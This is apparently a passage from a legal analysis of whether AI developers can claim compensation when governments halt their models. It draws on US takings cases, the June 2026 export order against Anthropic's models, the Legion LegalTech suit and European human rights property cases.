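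The owner still had to prove with solid evidence that this value existed. The Court suggested comparing the laundry's profits with a normal return on its buildings and machines. Average profits were about $39,000 a year. On the company's own valuation of its plant, some $650,000, the return was only 6%, and the government argued that this left no profit to attribute to the customer base. But the government's experts had valued the plant much lower, which raised the return to about 9%. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if it put a very high value on its data centres and then claimed that its customer base was also very valuable. Current losses wouldn't necessarily defeat its claim, because the Court accepted that even an unprofitable business can have customers worth paying for.

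A halted developer resembles the laundry in that it can't serve customers with the banned model or quickly replace it, but it may be able to offer them an older one. The laundry's formula covers only what customers would have contributed during the Army's stay. It pays nothing for customers who never came back, and losing such customers could be the largest part of an AI company's loss.

### Does a dangerous model have a market value?

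Nobody can buy a property once the government has taken it, so a court has to estimate what an informed buyer would have paid. It would make little sense for that estimate to include the effect of the halt order, since a ban would then wipe out the price and the government could ban anything without paying compensation. But the estimate should reflect the danger that prompted the order, because an informed buyer would know about it and offer less.

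The discount would depend on what was wrong with the model. If a new filter could fix it, as Anthropic says its filter did in June, a buyer would deduct the cost of the filter and the sales lost while engineers built it. If the danger came from an ability that nobody could remove, any private buyer would face the same lawsuits and risk of a lawful ban, so the price for general use might be close to zero. Even then, the model might be worth something to a few vetted customers, like those the Commerce Department allowed to use Mythos 5 again.

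In valuing a model, a court would probably ignore a price that only the government would pay, such as the large sum an intelligence agency might offer for a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The Supreme Court warned against assuming that the imaginary buyer used to set market value has the same opportunities as a government with the power to seize property.

### A 19-day example

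The figures in this example are invented. A halt order shuts down a model for 19 days. The model earns $40 million a day when it is running, and the shutdown saves the developer $25 million a day in costs.

| | Per day | Over 19 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $40 million | $760 million |
| Costs avoided | $25 million | $475 million |
| Lost operating profit | $15 million | $285 million |

The developer would be unwise to claim $760 million, because it never spent $475 million of that amount. The remaining $285 million depends heavily on which costs the developer could avoid. If it had to keep paying for most of its chips and could save only $10 million a day, its loss would be $570 million. The government would answer that the developer could have used the idle chips for other work.

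The government would also dispute how much of the loss the order caused. If the order barred only foreigners, as in June, and they accounted for 40% of the profit in the example, government lawyers would put the loss at $114 million, even if the developer had cut off everyone to comply. Customers who moved to the company's other models would reduce the figure further.

A court following *Kimball Laundry* would start from rent instead. If the model was worth $10 billion on the day of the order, and investors in such a risky asset expect 12% a year, the return for 19 days is about $62 million, far below the lost profit. But the laundry's rent also covered normal depreciation. If the model loses half its value in a year through ageing, 19 days of depreciation at a steady rate adds about $260 million, bringing the rent to roughly $323 million.

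This is probably a developer's best way to get paid for obsolescence. It only has to prove that a tenant would expect to pay for using up part of the model's short life, not that particular customers left for good. The government would object that it never used the model and that rivals made it obsolete. A court might accept that objection, or reject the $10 billion valuation as guesswork.

All of these sums assume that the developer has proved a taking. It probably couldn't do so after an ordinary 19-day halt, and it would then receive nothing under the Fifth Amendment.

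### Could the government get Anthropic at a discount?

Porcaro argued in November 2026 that seizing Anthropic's two special shares, which carry control but no claim on profits, might cost far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking from investors. One share lets the trust that holds it appoint a majority of the board, and the other gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

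Porcaro doesn't think the price would be zero, because control of Anthropic is worth something. He also thinks ordinary shareholders might have a surprisingly weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and the prospectus warns that the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests.

The two shares illustrate the valuation problem in *Kimball Laundry*. They have no market price, and a court wouldn't count their usefulness to the government, however great. It could still ask what a private buyer would pay for control, and that might be a lot.

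Part of the argument also applies to a halt. The government pays for the property it takes, which may be worth much less than the company, so an order against one model can't justify a claim for the whole market valuation. But the discount doesn't apply, because it depends on separating control from profits, and a halt order directly reduces profits while leaving control unchanged. Porcaro's remark that shareholders would have an easier case after a shutdown fits an order that closes the whole business much better than one that stops a single model for a few weeks.

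A government that held both shares might not need a halt order, because it could appoint directors who would switch the model off. The shareholders would then have to argue that by seizing two shares with no claim on profits, the government had also taken the value of their own shares.

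## How would a developer bring a claim in the United States?

A developer seeking compensation from the federal government would sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, which mostly hears claims for money against the United States and has no juries. The Tucker Act gives the court this power. District courts, the ordinary federal trial courts, can hear such claims only up to $10,000, and a large AI developer's claim would probably exceed that limit.

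In the complaint, the developer has to state what property it owned, what the government did to it and when. The government usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the developer would have no right to payment even if everything it alleges is true. If the claim survives, the two sides exchange documents and expert valuations, and a judge holds a trial. The loser can appeal to the Federal Circuit and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, though the Court rarely agrees. The Treasury pays a final award from a permanent fund, so Congress doesn't have to approve the money separately.

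This process is slow. The landlords in *Darby*, who wanted payment for the pandemic ban on evictions, sued in July 2021. By May 2026, the dispute had only just moved on to the amount of compensation, according to Hoodline's *Dallas landlord leads billion dollar showdown over COVID eviction ban* (2026).

The developer must file within six years of the taking, so a claim over the June 2026 order would have to reach the court by June 2032. In *John R. Sand & Gravel v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court held that judges must enforce this limit even if the government doesn't raise it. Talks with the Commerce Department don't extend the deadline.

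Even a developer that wins its compensation claim in full gets only money, and the order stays in force. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that an owner usually can't get an injunction against a taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. But a company whose best product is off the market wants the product back far more than it wants compensation years later, so it will first want to go to another court and argue that the order is illegal.

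Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labelled it a security risk. A federal judge ruled for the company in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A divided appeals court then sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider.

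### Unlawful but authorised

A developer that argues an order is illegal can damage its later claim for compensation. Only an authorised act can be a taking, because Congress controls federal spending and an official acting without authority shouldn't be able to commit the Treasury to pay. If the developer persuades one court that the Commerce Department had no power to stop its model, government lawyers can tell the next court that the order was unauthorised and so no compensation is owed.

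The government spent months defending the CDC's power to stop evictions. After the Supreme Court made clear in August 2021 that the CDC almost certainly lacked that power, the government argued in *Darby* that the landlords could recover nothing because the ban had been unauthorised. The trial judge accepted that argument.

The Federal Circuit reversed the decision, 2–1. Judge Prost (2024), in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, explained that "authorized" does not mean "lawful" in this area of law. The government is normally responsible for what its officials do within the normal scope of their duties, for example when they try in good faith to apply a statute and get it wrong. It is normally not responsible if they step outside those duties, or if they defy an explicit prohibition or some other clear sign of what Congress intended. Prost drew this distinction from a long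 line of older cases, including these:

| Case | What officials did | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| *Great Falls* (1888) | Took land for a dam, allegedly beyond the area Congress had approved | Yes |
| *Eyherabide* (1965) | Dropped shells and fuel tanks on or near private land by a gunnery range | Yes |
| *Del-Rio* (1998) | Refused a drilling permit, perhaps by misreading a statute | Yes |
| *Hooe* (1910) | Stayed in a basement after Congress had capped the rent for the building | No |
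| *North American Transportation* (1920) | An army general seized property when only the Secretary of War could | No |
| *NBH Land* (1978) | Pursued a military base expansion that Congress had twice rejected | No |

The CDC's eviction ban was authorised in this sense. Stopping disease from crossing state lines is one of the agency's core functions, and several judges had accepted its reading of the statute. Congress had also extended the ban by a month.

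Judge Dyk dissented, arguing that only Congress can commit public money, so an agency that exceeds its statutory authority can't create a duty to pay, and the owner's only remedy is an injunction. Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, reports his warning that the landlords' claims could cost more than $50 billion. This concern is serious because, under *Darby*, an agency's honest mistake can leave the government owing a huge sum. But under Dyk's rule the government could avoid paying because its agency had exceeded its powers, and owners would get nothing for the months before a court stopped it. The full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case in June 2025, by seven votes to three. The government did not seek Supreme Court review by its deadline that November, so *Darby* now binds the Court of Federal Claims.

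The June 2026 order would probably count as authorised too, because applying the export rules is part of the Commerce Department's job, even if the department was wrong to think that they cover a chatbot. A developer could undermine this argument by showing that officials acted out of spite, since they would no longer appear to be applying the statute in good faith. A developer that also wants compensation is safer arguing that officials honestly misread an unclear law.

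### The company that made bump stocks

*Darby* has already helped a business that a federal ban closed completely. Slide Fire says it was the only American maker of bump stocks from 2010 to 2018. It had about 85,000 of them destroyed to comply with the rule that *Cargill* later overturned. In June 2026, Judge Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC, et al. v. The United States*, let the company seek compensation for the devices.

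Slide Fire also sought compensation for ten patents, which it still owned but could not use to make or sell anything. The judge held that patents are property under the takings clause and that the company could try to prove a total loss of their value. The ruling could help an AI developer because model weights are also intangible, and the Federal Circuit declined in 2014 to decide whether the total-loss rule covers intangible property.

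The government argued that any loss was temporary because the rule was no longer in force. The judge answered that officials had meant the ban to be permanent, and that its later defeat in court didn't change this. A developer could use that reasoning against an order to withdraw a model permanently, but much less easily against a pause for safety tests. The ruling comes from one trial judge, and Slide Fire still has to prove its losses. Other owners in the same litigation first sued in March 2019.

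### Two suits at once

A developer that wants both its model back and compensation needs two suits in different courts. This is risky because under 28 U.S.C. § 1500, which dates from 1868, the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while the same plaintiff has another suit over it pending against the United States in a different court.

In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), a Native American nation said the government had mismanaged assets it held in trust. The nation asked a district court for a full accounting, and the next day it sued for money in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court barred the second suit, holding that two suits concern the same claim if they rest on substantially the same facts, even if the plaintiff wants something different from each court.

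A developer could finish challenging the order and then sue for money, as long as it sues within six years. It could also sue for money first. Under *Tecon Engineers v. United States* (1965), the bar applies only if the other suit is already pending when the developer sues for money, so it could file that claim and then seek an injunction later the same day. The Supreme Court criticised *Tecon* in 2011 but did not overrule it, and a careful lawyer might not rely on it for a billion-dollar claim. Anthropic's suits over the Pentagon's label shouldn't block a claim over the June order, because the facts are different.

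Section 1500 restricts only a plaintiff's own suits. The landlords in *Darby* could rely on a challenge by other landlords, and the bump stock owners benefited from someone else's case. When an order names a single developer, fewer others could challenge it, though a customer might.

### Why damages are hard to get

If officials broke the law, a developer may want damages rather than compensation, to cover its whole loss, including the customers who never came back. But the United States has sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue it for money unless Congress has agreed.

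The Federal Tort Claims Act makes the government liable for many wrongs by its employees, much as a private employer would be. But its exceptions cover most of what a halted developer would complain about. They exclude claims over decisions that call for a policy judgement, acts by an employee who is carefully carrying out a statute or regulation (even an invalid one), and interference with contracts. The Supreme Court has also held that the act doesn't cover violations of the Constitution as such, and it has made suits against individual officials nearly impossible where national security is involved.

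The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, lets courts cancel unlawful orders but doesn't provide damages. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual provisions on court review. A developer halted under export rules may therefore struggle to get even the order cancelled.

The developer could still argue that the order violates the Constitution or lies wholly outside the agency's powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called the second argument "essentially a Hail Mary pass" (a desperate long throw in American football). The argument is available only when an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and broken a specific prohibition in a statute. But under *Darby*, an official who defies an explicit prohibition has probably acted without authority. Evidence that would get the order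 lifted could therefore also defeat the claim for compensation.

### Tariffs and other money the government kept

Owners can recover more easily when the government has their money. An illegal exaction claim seeks the return of money that officials unlawfully made someone pay, and a plaintiff can bring it without finding a statute that promises repayment. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that President Trump had used to impose tariffs, does not authorise tariffs. Out of Games' *Nintendo Sues The US Government Over Donald Trump's "Unlawful" Usage of Tariffs* reports that the console maker Nintendo was among the importers that sued for refunds. Customs records showed how much each importer had paid, and the Treasury could return that amount.

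A halt order deprives the developer of sales revenue, but the government doesn't receive that money. Smith rejected Slide Fire's exaction claim for the value of its bump stocks for essentially this reason. But the judge let the company claim the cost of destroying them, because federal agents had allegedly refused to do it themselves, which saved the government the expense. The ruling followed *Aerolineas Argentinas v. United States* (1996), in which immigration officials had unlawfully made airlines pay to house and guard asylum seekers.

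A developer that had to destroy its own weights under an unlawful order could also claim the cost of doing so, but deleting files costs little. The computing power needed for safety tests is worth more. If officials unlawfully made a developer run the government's tests at its own expense, the developer could argue that the government had kept money it would otherwise have spent on them. Anthropic would find it hard to make that argument about the computing power it promised in June 2026, because it agreed to provide it.

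### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known suit over the suspension of Fable 5 came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose, California, sells software that drafts court documents for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), so they were among the foreigners the order covered. The company said it had instantly lost the latest tool central to its development work. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could not make up lost ground afterwards.

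Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that the defendants included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic was not a party. In its complaint, Legion alleged that the government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export control act, the 1977 emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act. The government would surely have replied that export decisions are exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion could have answered that the exemption covers only decisions made under the export control act, and that a ban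 on using a chatbot isn't such a decision. Legion also argued that the model's output counted as "informational materials", which the emergency powers law protects from control, as Harvard Law Review notes. That argument was unlikely to succeed because Commerce had relied on other legislation.

Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. Press accounts of the suit mention no takings claim, and the district court couldn't have heard a large one.

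The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. Once an order is lifted, a suit that only seeks to cancel it has little left to achieve, but a claim for compensation can continue, as *First English* shows.

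### Why customers and investors have weaker claims

Legion could still sue for compensation until June 2032, but it would probably lose. The order restricted Anthropic's product, and under *Omnia* the government doesn't take a contract merely by making it impossible to perform. Smith's ruling describes two later cases that would also weaken Legion's claim. In one, Huntleigh had screened passengers for airlines until Congress moved airport security to the federal government after the September 11 attacks. The Federal Circuit accepted in 2008 that Huntleigh's contracts were property but denied compensation, because the new rules were aimed at the airlines' duty to provide security, not at the contracts.

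In *Taylor v. United States* (2020), a couple had leased land beside an Air Force base to a wind farm company. The Air Force suggested that the company wouldn't get clearance to build, and the company used its right to end the lease. The couple lost nothing that the lease guaranteed them. Many AI customers would face the same difficulty if their contracts let the developer suspend a model to comply with the law.

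A customer's claim would be stronger if officials had specifically told the developer to drop that customer. In *A & D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014), car dealers said the government had made General Motors and Chrysler end the dealers' franchises in return for rescue money. The Federal Circuit thought this might be a taking because the government had allegedly targeted the dealers' contracts, but it required the dealers to show that they had actually lost value.

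Investors usually cannot sue over a company's losses themselves, because the claim belongs to the company. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government rescued the insurer AIG in return for almost 80% of its shares. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued, arguing that the deal was illegal. The Federal Circuit held in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to pursue it. If Anthropic's directors decided not to sue over the June order because they wanted to keep good relations with Washington, most shareholders would have to accept that decision.

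### Claims against a state

The Tucker Act doesn't apply if a state or city issues the halt order. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a Pennsylvania town required a landowner to admit visitors to a suspected graveyard on her farm. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that once a local government has taken property without paying, the owner can sue in federal court without first trying the state courts. But the civil rights statute behind such suits doesn't allow claims against a state itself. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), landowners blamed a highway barrier for flooding their property and sued Texas directly under the takings clause. The Court unanimously declined to decide whether owners can do that, because Texas law gave them a way to claim compensation. An AI developer halted by a city could start in federal court, while one halted by California would probably have to seek payment in California's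 own courts. The developer halted by California could still ask a federal court to stop state officials from enforcing an unconstitutional order.

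## What does the European Convention on Human Rights require?

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty between the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. A company that has tried the national courts without success can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The property article, A1P1, is in a protocol that every member except Switzerland and Monaco has ratified. The United States is not a member, so A1P1 gave Anthropic no claim over the June 2026 order. The article would apply if a European government halted a model, even one built by an American company.

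The European Court of Human Rights asks, in order, whether the company had a "possession", whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was lawful, whether it served the general interest, and whether it struck a fair balance between that interest and the company's rights. The question of balance is most often decisive, according to the Court's *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), a summary by its staff.

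### The three rules

The European Court of Human Rights' reading of Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 (A1P1) comes from a planning dispute, *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). Stockholm had obtained permits to expropriate two properties, one lasting 23 years and the other eight, and had banned building on them in the meantime. The city never used either permit, but the owners spent those years unable to build and unsure whether they would keep their land.

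The Court found three rules in the article. The first protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, the second sets conditions for depriving people of possessions, and the third lets states control the use of property. Judges usually check whether a measure is a deprivation or a control of use, and apply the first rule if it is neither. The Stockholm permits came under the first rule because they were only a first step towards taking the land. The Court held by ten votes to nine that the owners had borne "an individual and excessive burden", which would have been acceptable only if they could have asked for shorter permits or claimed compensation.

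A developer could cite this case if a government kept a threat of seizure hanging over its model for years without carrying it out.

### What counts as a possession?

"Possession" has its own meaning under the Convention, so it matters little how national law classifies an asset. The guide lists patents, copyrights, trade marks, company shares and the exclusive right to use an internet domain name, but not model weights. For non-physical assets, the Court considers whether they carry financial rights and have economic value, so weights that customers pay billions to use would almost certainly qualify.

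Licences to run a business also count as possessions. US courts usually don't treat a revocable permit as property, but the European Court of Human Rights treats one as a possession at least until the state revokes it, provided the holder has met its conditions. In *Eólica de S. Julião v. Portugal* (2024), a company's licence to run wind turbines depended on a noise study it never produced, so the company had no possession. A developer that had skipped a compulsory safety test would be in the same position.

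A company still waiting for permission usually has no possession for the Convention to protect. In *AmberCore v. Lithuania* (2023), two companies wanted to build a data centre, but the authorities refused a permit on national security grounds. The companies disputed how the authorities had applied the law, and the Lithuanian courts ruled against them. The European Court of Human Rights held that they had no legitimate expectation, which is a hope with a firm enough basis in law to count as a possession.

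The Convention protects goodwill as a possession, but it protects future income only if the company has already earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. An AI developer could therefore rely on its existing customer base and on unpaid invoices for past use of its model, but not on next year's subscriptions. This distinction is hard to apply to a company whose value depends almost entirely on what investors expect it to earn.

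### Deprivation or control of use?

If a state deprives a company of its property, it must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. Paying nothing is justifiable only in exceptional circumstances. The Court found such circumstances in *Jahn v. Germany* (2005), which concerned land that heirs in the former East Germany had to give up after reunification. If the state only controls how the company uses its property, the absence of payment is a factor in deciding whether the measure strikes a fair balance, but it can't establish a violation by itself.

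Even for a deprivation, the Convention doesn't always require compensation at full market value. In *James v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the Court accepted as social reform a law that let tenants with long leases buy their homes from the Duke of Westminster's estate, sometimes for much less than the market price. *Lithgow v. the United Kingdom* (1986) concerned Britain's 1977 nationalisation of its aircraft and shipbuilding companies. Parliament based compensation on what the shares would have been worth in the six months to February 1974, and former owners complained that this ignored later growth. The Court said it would respect Parliament's judgement unless that judgement was "manifestly without reasonable foundation", and found no violation.

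A formula like the one in *Lithgow* could severely undercompensate a fast-growing AI developer. A price based on Anthropic's value three years earlier, for example, would be a tiny fraction of its current worth. Britain chose an early valuation date partly to keep the nationalisation plan from affecting the price, but a developer could argue that a date a few weeks before the announcement would achieve the same thing.

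Seizing the weights or the company would be a deprivation, but a halt order would nearly always be a control of use. The Court does consider a measure's effects as well as its legal form. In *Papamichalopoulos v. Greece* (1993), the navy had built a base on private land without formally expropriating it, and the owners could neither enter the land nor sell it. The Court treated this as expropriation in fact. A developer that can still run its model for research has lost much less than those landowners. A developer would have a serious argument that a halt order was expropriation in fact only if the order permanently banned every use of the weights.

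Deletion orders are harder to classify as either a deprivation or a control of use. In *Bio d'Ardennes v. Belgium* (2019), officials had a company's cattle slaughtered because they were infected with brucellosis, a disease that can spread to people. The Court called this a control of use, even though the loss was permanent, and accepted that Belgium need not pay compensation. The company had broken animal health rules several times. But in *Andonoski v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2015), the state permanently confiscated a car after someone other than its owner had used it to smuggle migrants, and the Court treated that as a deprivation. A developer that had followed every rule would compare itself to the car's owner, while the government would say it was destroying a hazard, like the infected cattle.

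The Court may also ask whether officials needed to take as much as they did. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), police had kept a man's server for about seven and a half months while investigating other people. The Court found a violation, noting that the police could have copied the data they needed and returned it. Investigators who wanted to examine a model would face the same objection if they kept the only servers that could run it.

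### Lawfulness and the general interest

An interference with property must have a basis in national law, and that law must be accessible and precise enough for a company to foresee the consequences of its actions. The law may use broad terms, and companies have to take legal advice. But the law must also protect owners against arbitrary decisions, normally by giving them a reasonable chance to challenge the measure.

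If the order was unlawful, the Court usually finds a violation without weighing anything else. If a European ministry had stopped a chatbot under export rules that didn't clearly cover chatbots, the developer's best argument would be the doubts that scholars raised about the June order. But national courts would interpret the export rules first, and the Court would overrule them only if their interpretation was arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable.

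Governments rarely have difficulty showing that a measure serves the general interest. The Court gives them a wide margin of appreciation, or room for their own judgement, because it thinks national authorities know their society's needs better than an international court does. It has accepted aims as varied as road safety, nature conservation and lower alcohol consumption. Preventing cyberattacks would surely qualify. A developer that accused officials of using safety as a pretext would probably lose at this step, though its evidence might still help when the Court considered whether the measure struck a fair balance between the general interest and the developer's property rights.

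### Businesses that lost

Most of the businesses that lost had broken a rule or had reason to expect the restriction. Tre Traktörer ran a restaurant in Helsingborg, Sweden. Officials revoked its licence to serve alcohol after finding irregularities in its accounts of alcohol sales, and the restaurant soon closed. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), the Court accepted that the revocation was severe and that officials could have chosen a milder measure, but it found no violation of A1P1, given the importance of Sweden's alcohol policy.

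In *Fredin v. Sweden* (1991), officials had revoked a couple's permit to dig gravel on their land. Since 1973, Swedish law had let officials revoke such permits without compensation once they were ten years old, and the Fredins made their main investments several years after that change. The Court held that they could not reasonably have expected to continue for long. Officials had also given them three years to close the pit, and later another 11 months. An AI developer ordered to stop the same evening would have had no such time to close down, but if it had trained its model under a law that allowed revocation, its claim would have the same main weakness as the Fredins' claim.

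A company's claim can fail even without a transition period if the state acts against a serious threat to health. In 1996 Britain banned the use of meat from cattle heads because of evidence that people might catch a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The ban destroyed businesses that specialised in removing this meat. In *Pinnacle Meat Processors v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, classed the ban as a control of use and rejected the businesses' claim. Scientists were far from certain about the danger at the time, so the case would help a government that halted a model on early evidence.

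*O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development v. Ireland* (2018) involved something closer to a short suspension. The company collected young mussels from an Irish harbour and grew them for sale. In 2008 Ireland temporarily banned the collection, because the EU's top court had found that Ireland had failed to protect the site properly. The company had nothing to sell two years later, when those mussels would have matured. The Irish High Court awarded it damages, but the Supreme Court reversed the award. The Strasbourg court found no violation of A1P1, because the company knew that it worked in a protected area, the ban was temporary, and the company hadn't had to stop all its operations.

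The mussel company's loss came long after the ban, and an AI developer might likewise lose customers long after a halt. The Court didn't treat the delay as a reason to order payment. But the government's own failures had led to the ban, and a court that gave less weight to the environmental aim might have given more to those failures.

### The British handgun ban

In March 1996 a man with four handguns killed 16 children and a teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. Parliament banned nearly all private handguns the following year. It also set up payment schemes for owners and dealers who surrendered their guns:

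- a flat £150 for each large-calibre handgun
- a listed price, based on average retail value less about 25% for depreciation
- the full market value, which for dealers meant what they had paid for their stock plus 25%.

By early 1999 the government had paid out about £67 million, including £22 million to some 1,500 dealers, and expected the total to reach £120 million. The schemes covered guns, some ammunition, and equipment that was useless without a banned gun, but not lost business.

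Ian Edgar, a family-owned wholesaler in Liverpool, received £890,000. Handguns and related products had made up 30% of its sales, and its turnover had fallen by 22.3% in the year to March 1997. It asked the European Court of Human Rights for compensation for the damage to its business and goodwill. In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the court rejected the claim as manifestly ill-founded, without a full trial of the merits.

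Much of the claim was for future income, which A1P1 didn't cover, and the company's figures didn't separate that income from goodwill. The Court classed the rest as a control of use. Britain had regulated firearms since 1920 and had tightened the rules several times, so the company couldn't expect to go on selling any particular kind of gun. The company also kept its warehouse, its offices and most of its trade. The payment for stock also counted in the government's favour, because the extra 25% could be seen as compensation for some lost profit or goodwill.

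Claims by businesses with fewer other sources of income failed in two cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Denimark Limited and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the first applicant ran an indoor shooting centre that mainly served handgun owners. It estimated its lost goodwill at about £50,000 and its lost profit at £40,000 a year. In *Findlater v. the United Kingdom*, a Glasgow retailer had paid £2,600 for the goodwill of his handgun business only three years before the Dunblane shooting.

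For AI developers, the length of the regulatory history matters most. Gun dealers had worked under increasingly strict controls for more than 75 years, whereas developers trained many current models before any country had an AI licensing system. A large developer would find it harder to answer the argument that it can still trade, because it usually has other models to sell.

The payment formula also fits AI badly. A gun dealer has a stock of identical goods with invoices, but a developer has one set of weights that it made itself. If a government paid training costs plus 25%, a developer that had spent $1 billion on a failed model would receive $1.25 billion, while a developer that had spent $100 million on a successful model would receive $125 million.

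### Businesses that won

Moldova has lost two of the clearest business cases. In 1998, a company called Bimer obtained licences with no end date to run a duty-free shop and bar at a border crossing. It built and equipped the premises. In 2002, parliament restricted duty-free sales to a few kinds of location, such as international airports, and officials closed the shop. But another Moldovan law promised foreign investors ten years' protection from changes in legislation. In *Bimer v. Moldova* (2007), the Court found that the closure was unlawful and therefore violated A1P1. A government that attracts an AI company with a written promise of stable rules could lose for the same reason.

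Megadat.com was the largest internet provider in Moldova, with about 70% of the market by its own account. In 2003 the telecoms regulator cancelled its licences because it hadn't reported a change of address in the required way. Megadat had moved its headquarters from one of its existing offices to another, and had told the tax authority. Other companies that broke the regulator's rules got a three-month suspension and a warning, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova*, and Megadat appears to have been the only one to lose its licence. In 2008 the Court found a violation of the Convention. It wasn't convinced that the regulator had followed any genuine and consistent policy, and it criticised the Moldovan courts for failing to weigh the company's arguments.

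A developer in Anthropic's position would rely heavily on *Megadat*. If a European regulator withdrew one company's model and left similar models on sale, it would have to explain the difference in treatment. If it could point to a dangerous ability in the withdrawn model, its explanation would be much stronger than Moldova's, which was that a form had the wrong address.

The third successful claim came from the Vékony family, who had sold tobacco in their small Hungarian grocery since 1994. In 2012 Hungary made tobacco retail a state monopoly and cancelled existing licences, so shopkeepers had to compete for new ones. The family didn't get one and received no compensation. In *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. In a later case about the same reform, the Court recalled that the competition had seemed "on the verge of arbitrariness". Hungary had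 also rewritten the rules repeatedly and hastily, which left shopkeepers little time to adapt.

Hungary lost again in *Könyv-Tár v. Hungary* (2018), after it handed the distribution of school textbooks to a state body and private distributors lost their customers. The case would be a relevant comparison if a government halted a private model and then supplied its own to schools and hospitals.

The tobacco seller won and the gun dealers lost, even though tobacco kills far more people than handguns do in Hungary or Britain, so the danger of the product doesn't explain the different results. The Vékonys had done nothing wrong, and the state let other shops go on selling the same cigarettes, whereas the gun dealers had decades of warning and Parliament banned their product for everyone.

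The Court also considers procedure, which has become part of the A1P1 test since the older cases were decided. Tre Traktörer and the Fredins had no access to a court that could review the decisions against them. The Court held that this violated their right to a fair hearing under Article 6 of the Convention, but found no violation of A1P1. In *Capital Bank v. Bulgaria* (2005), the central bank revoked a bank's licence, which automatically led to liquidation, and no court would examine whether the bank was really insolvent. The Court found that this breached A1P1. The owner of a gravel pit closed today without any court review would have a better property claim than the Fredins had.

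### An Iranian bank in London

The European case most like the June 2026 order began in October 2009, when the UK Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank that the Treasury said had helped finance Iran's nuclear programme. The bank had no chance to respond before the order took effect. Because UK courts apply A1P1 directly under the Human Rights Act 1998, the bank challenged the order there, and the case never reached the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

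According to a 2015 High Court judgment published by The National Archives, the bank estimated its lost revenue at about $25 million a year and couldn't draw on €183 million it had deposited with its part-owned London subsidiary. It also lost important relationships with other banks. The courts accepted that the bank's goodwill in the United Kingdom was a possession, and that the order had stopped the bank from using that goodwill profitably.

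The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013, ruling by five votes to four that it was disproportionate and by six to three that the Treasury should have given the bank notice. The majority accepted that hindering a nuclear weapons programme was extremely important. But other Iranian banks could have handled the same business, and the Treasury hadn't explained why it had singled out this bank. The bank then claimed damages under the Human Rights Act, and the government settled in 2019.

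A developer could make almost the same argument if rival models had the capability that alarmed the government. The argument might not succeed, though, because the vote was narrow. The dissenters thought judges should defer to ministers on national security, and a different panel might have agreed with them.

### Two invented orders

In the first example, a national AI regulator suspends sales of a model for 60 days. An AI law gives it this power and lists the grounds for using it. The order specifies the test the model failed and what would fix the problem. The developer may still run the model internally, and a court hears its objections within ten days.

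In the second, a ministry withdraws a model indefinitely under an old trade law. It gives no reasons, no court can examine the evidence, and similar models from two rivals stay on sale. Neither government pays anything.

| Question | 60-day suspension | Indefinite withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a possession? | Yes, the weights and existing goodwill | Yes, the same |
| What kind of interference? | Control of use | Probably control of use |
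| Was it lawful? | Yes | Doubtful |
| Did it serve the general interest? | Yes | Probably |
| Was there a fair balance? | Probably | Probably not |

The developer would very likely lose its claim over the suspension. The European Court of Human Rights normally counts the temporary nature of a measure in the state's favour, and this suspension came with reasons, a time limit and prompt review. The developer could argue that blocking one kind of request would have been enough. The Court does consider milder alternatives, but a state doesn't lose merely because one existed. The result might change if the regulator kept renewing the order after the developer had fixed the fault.

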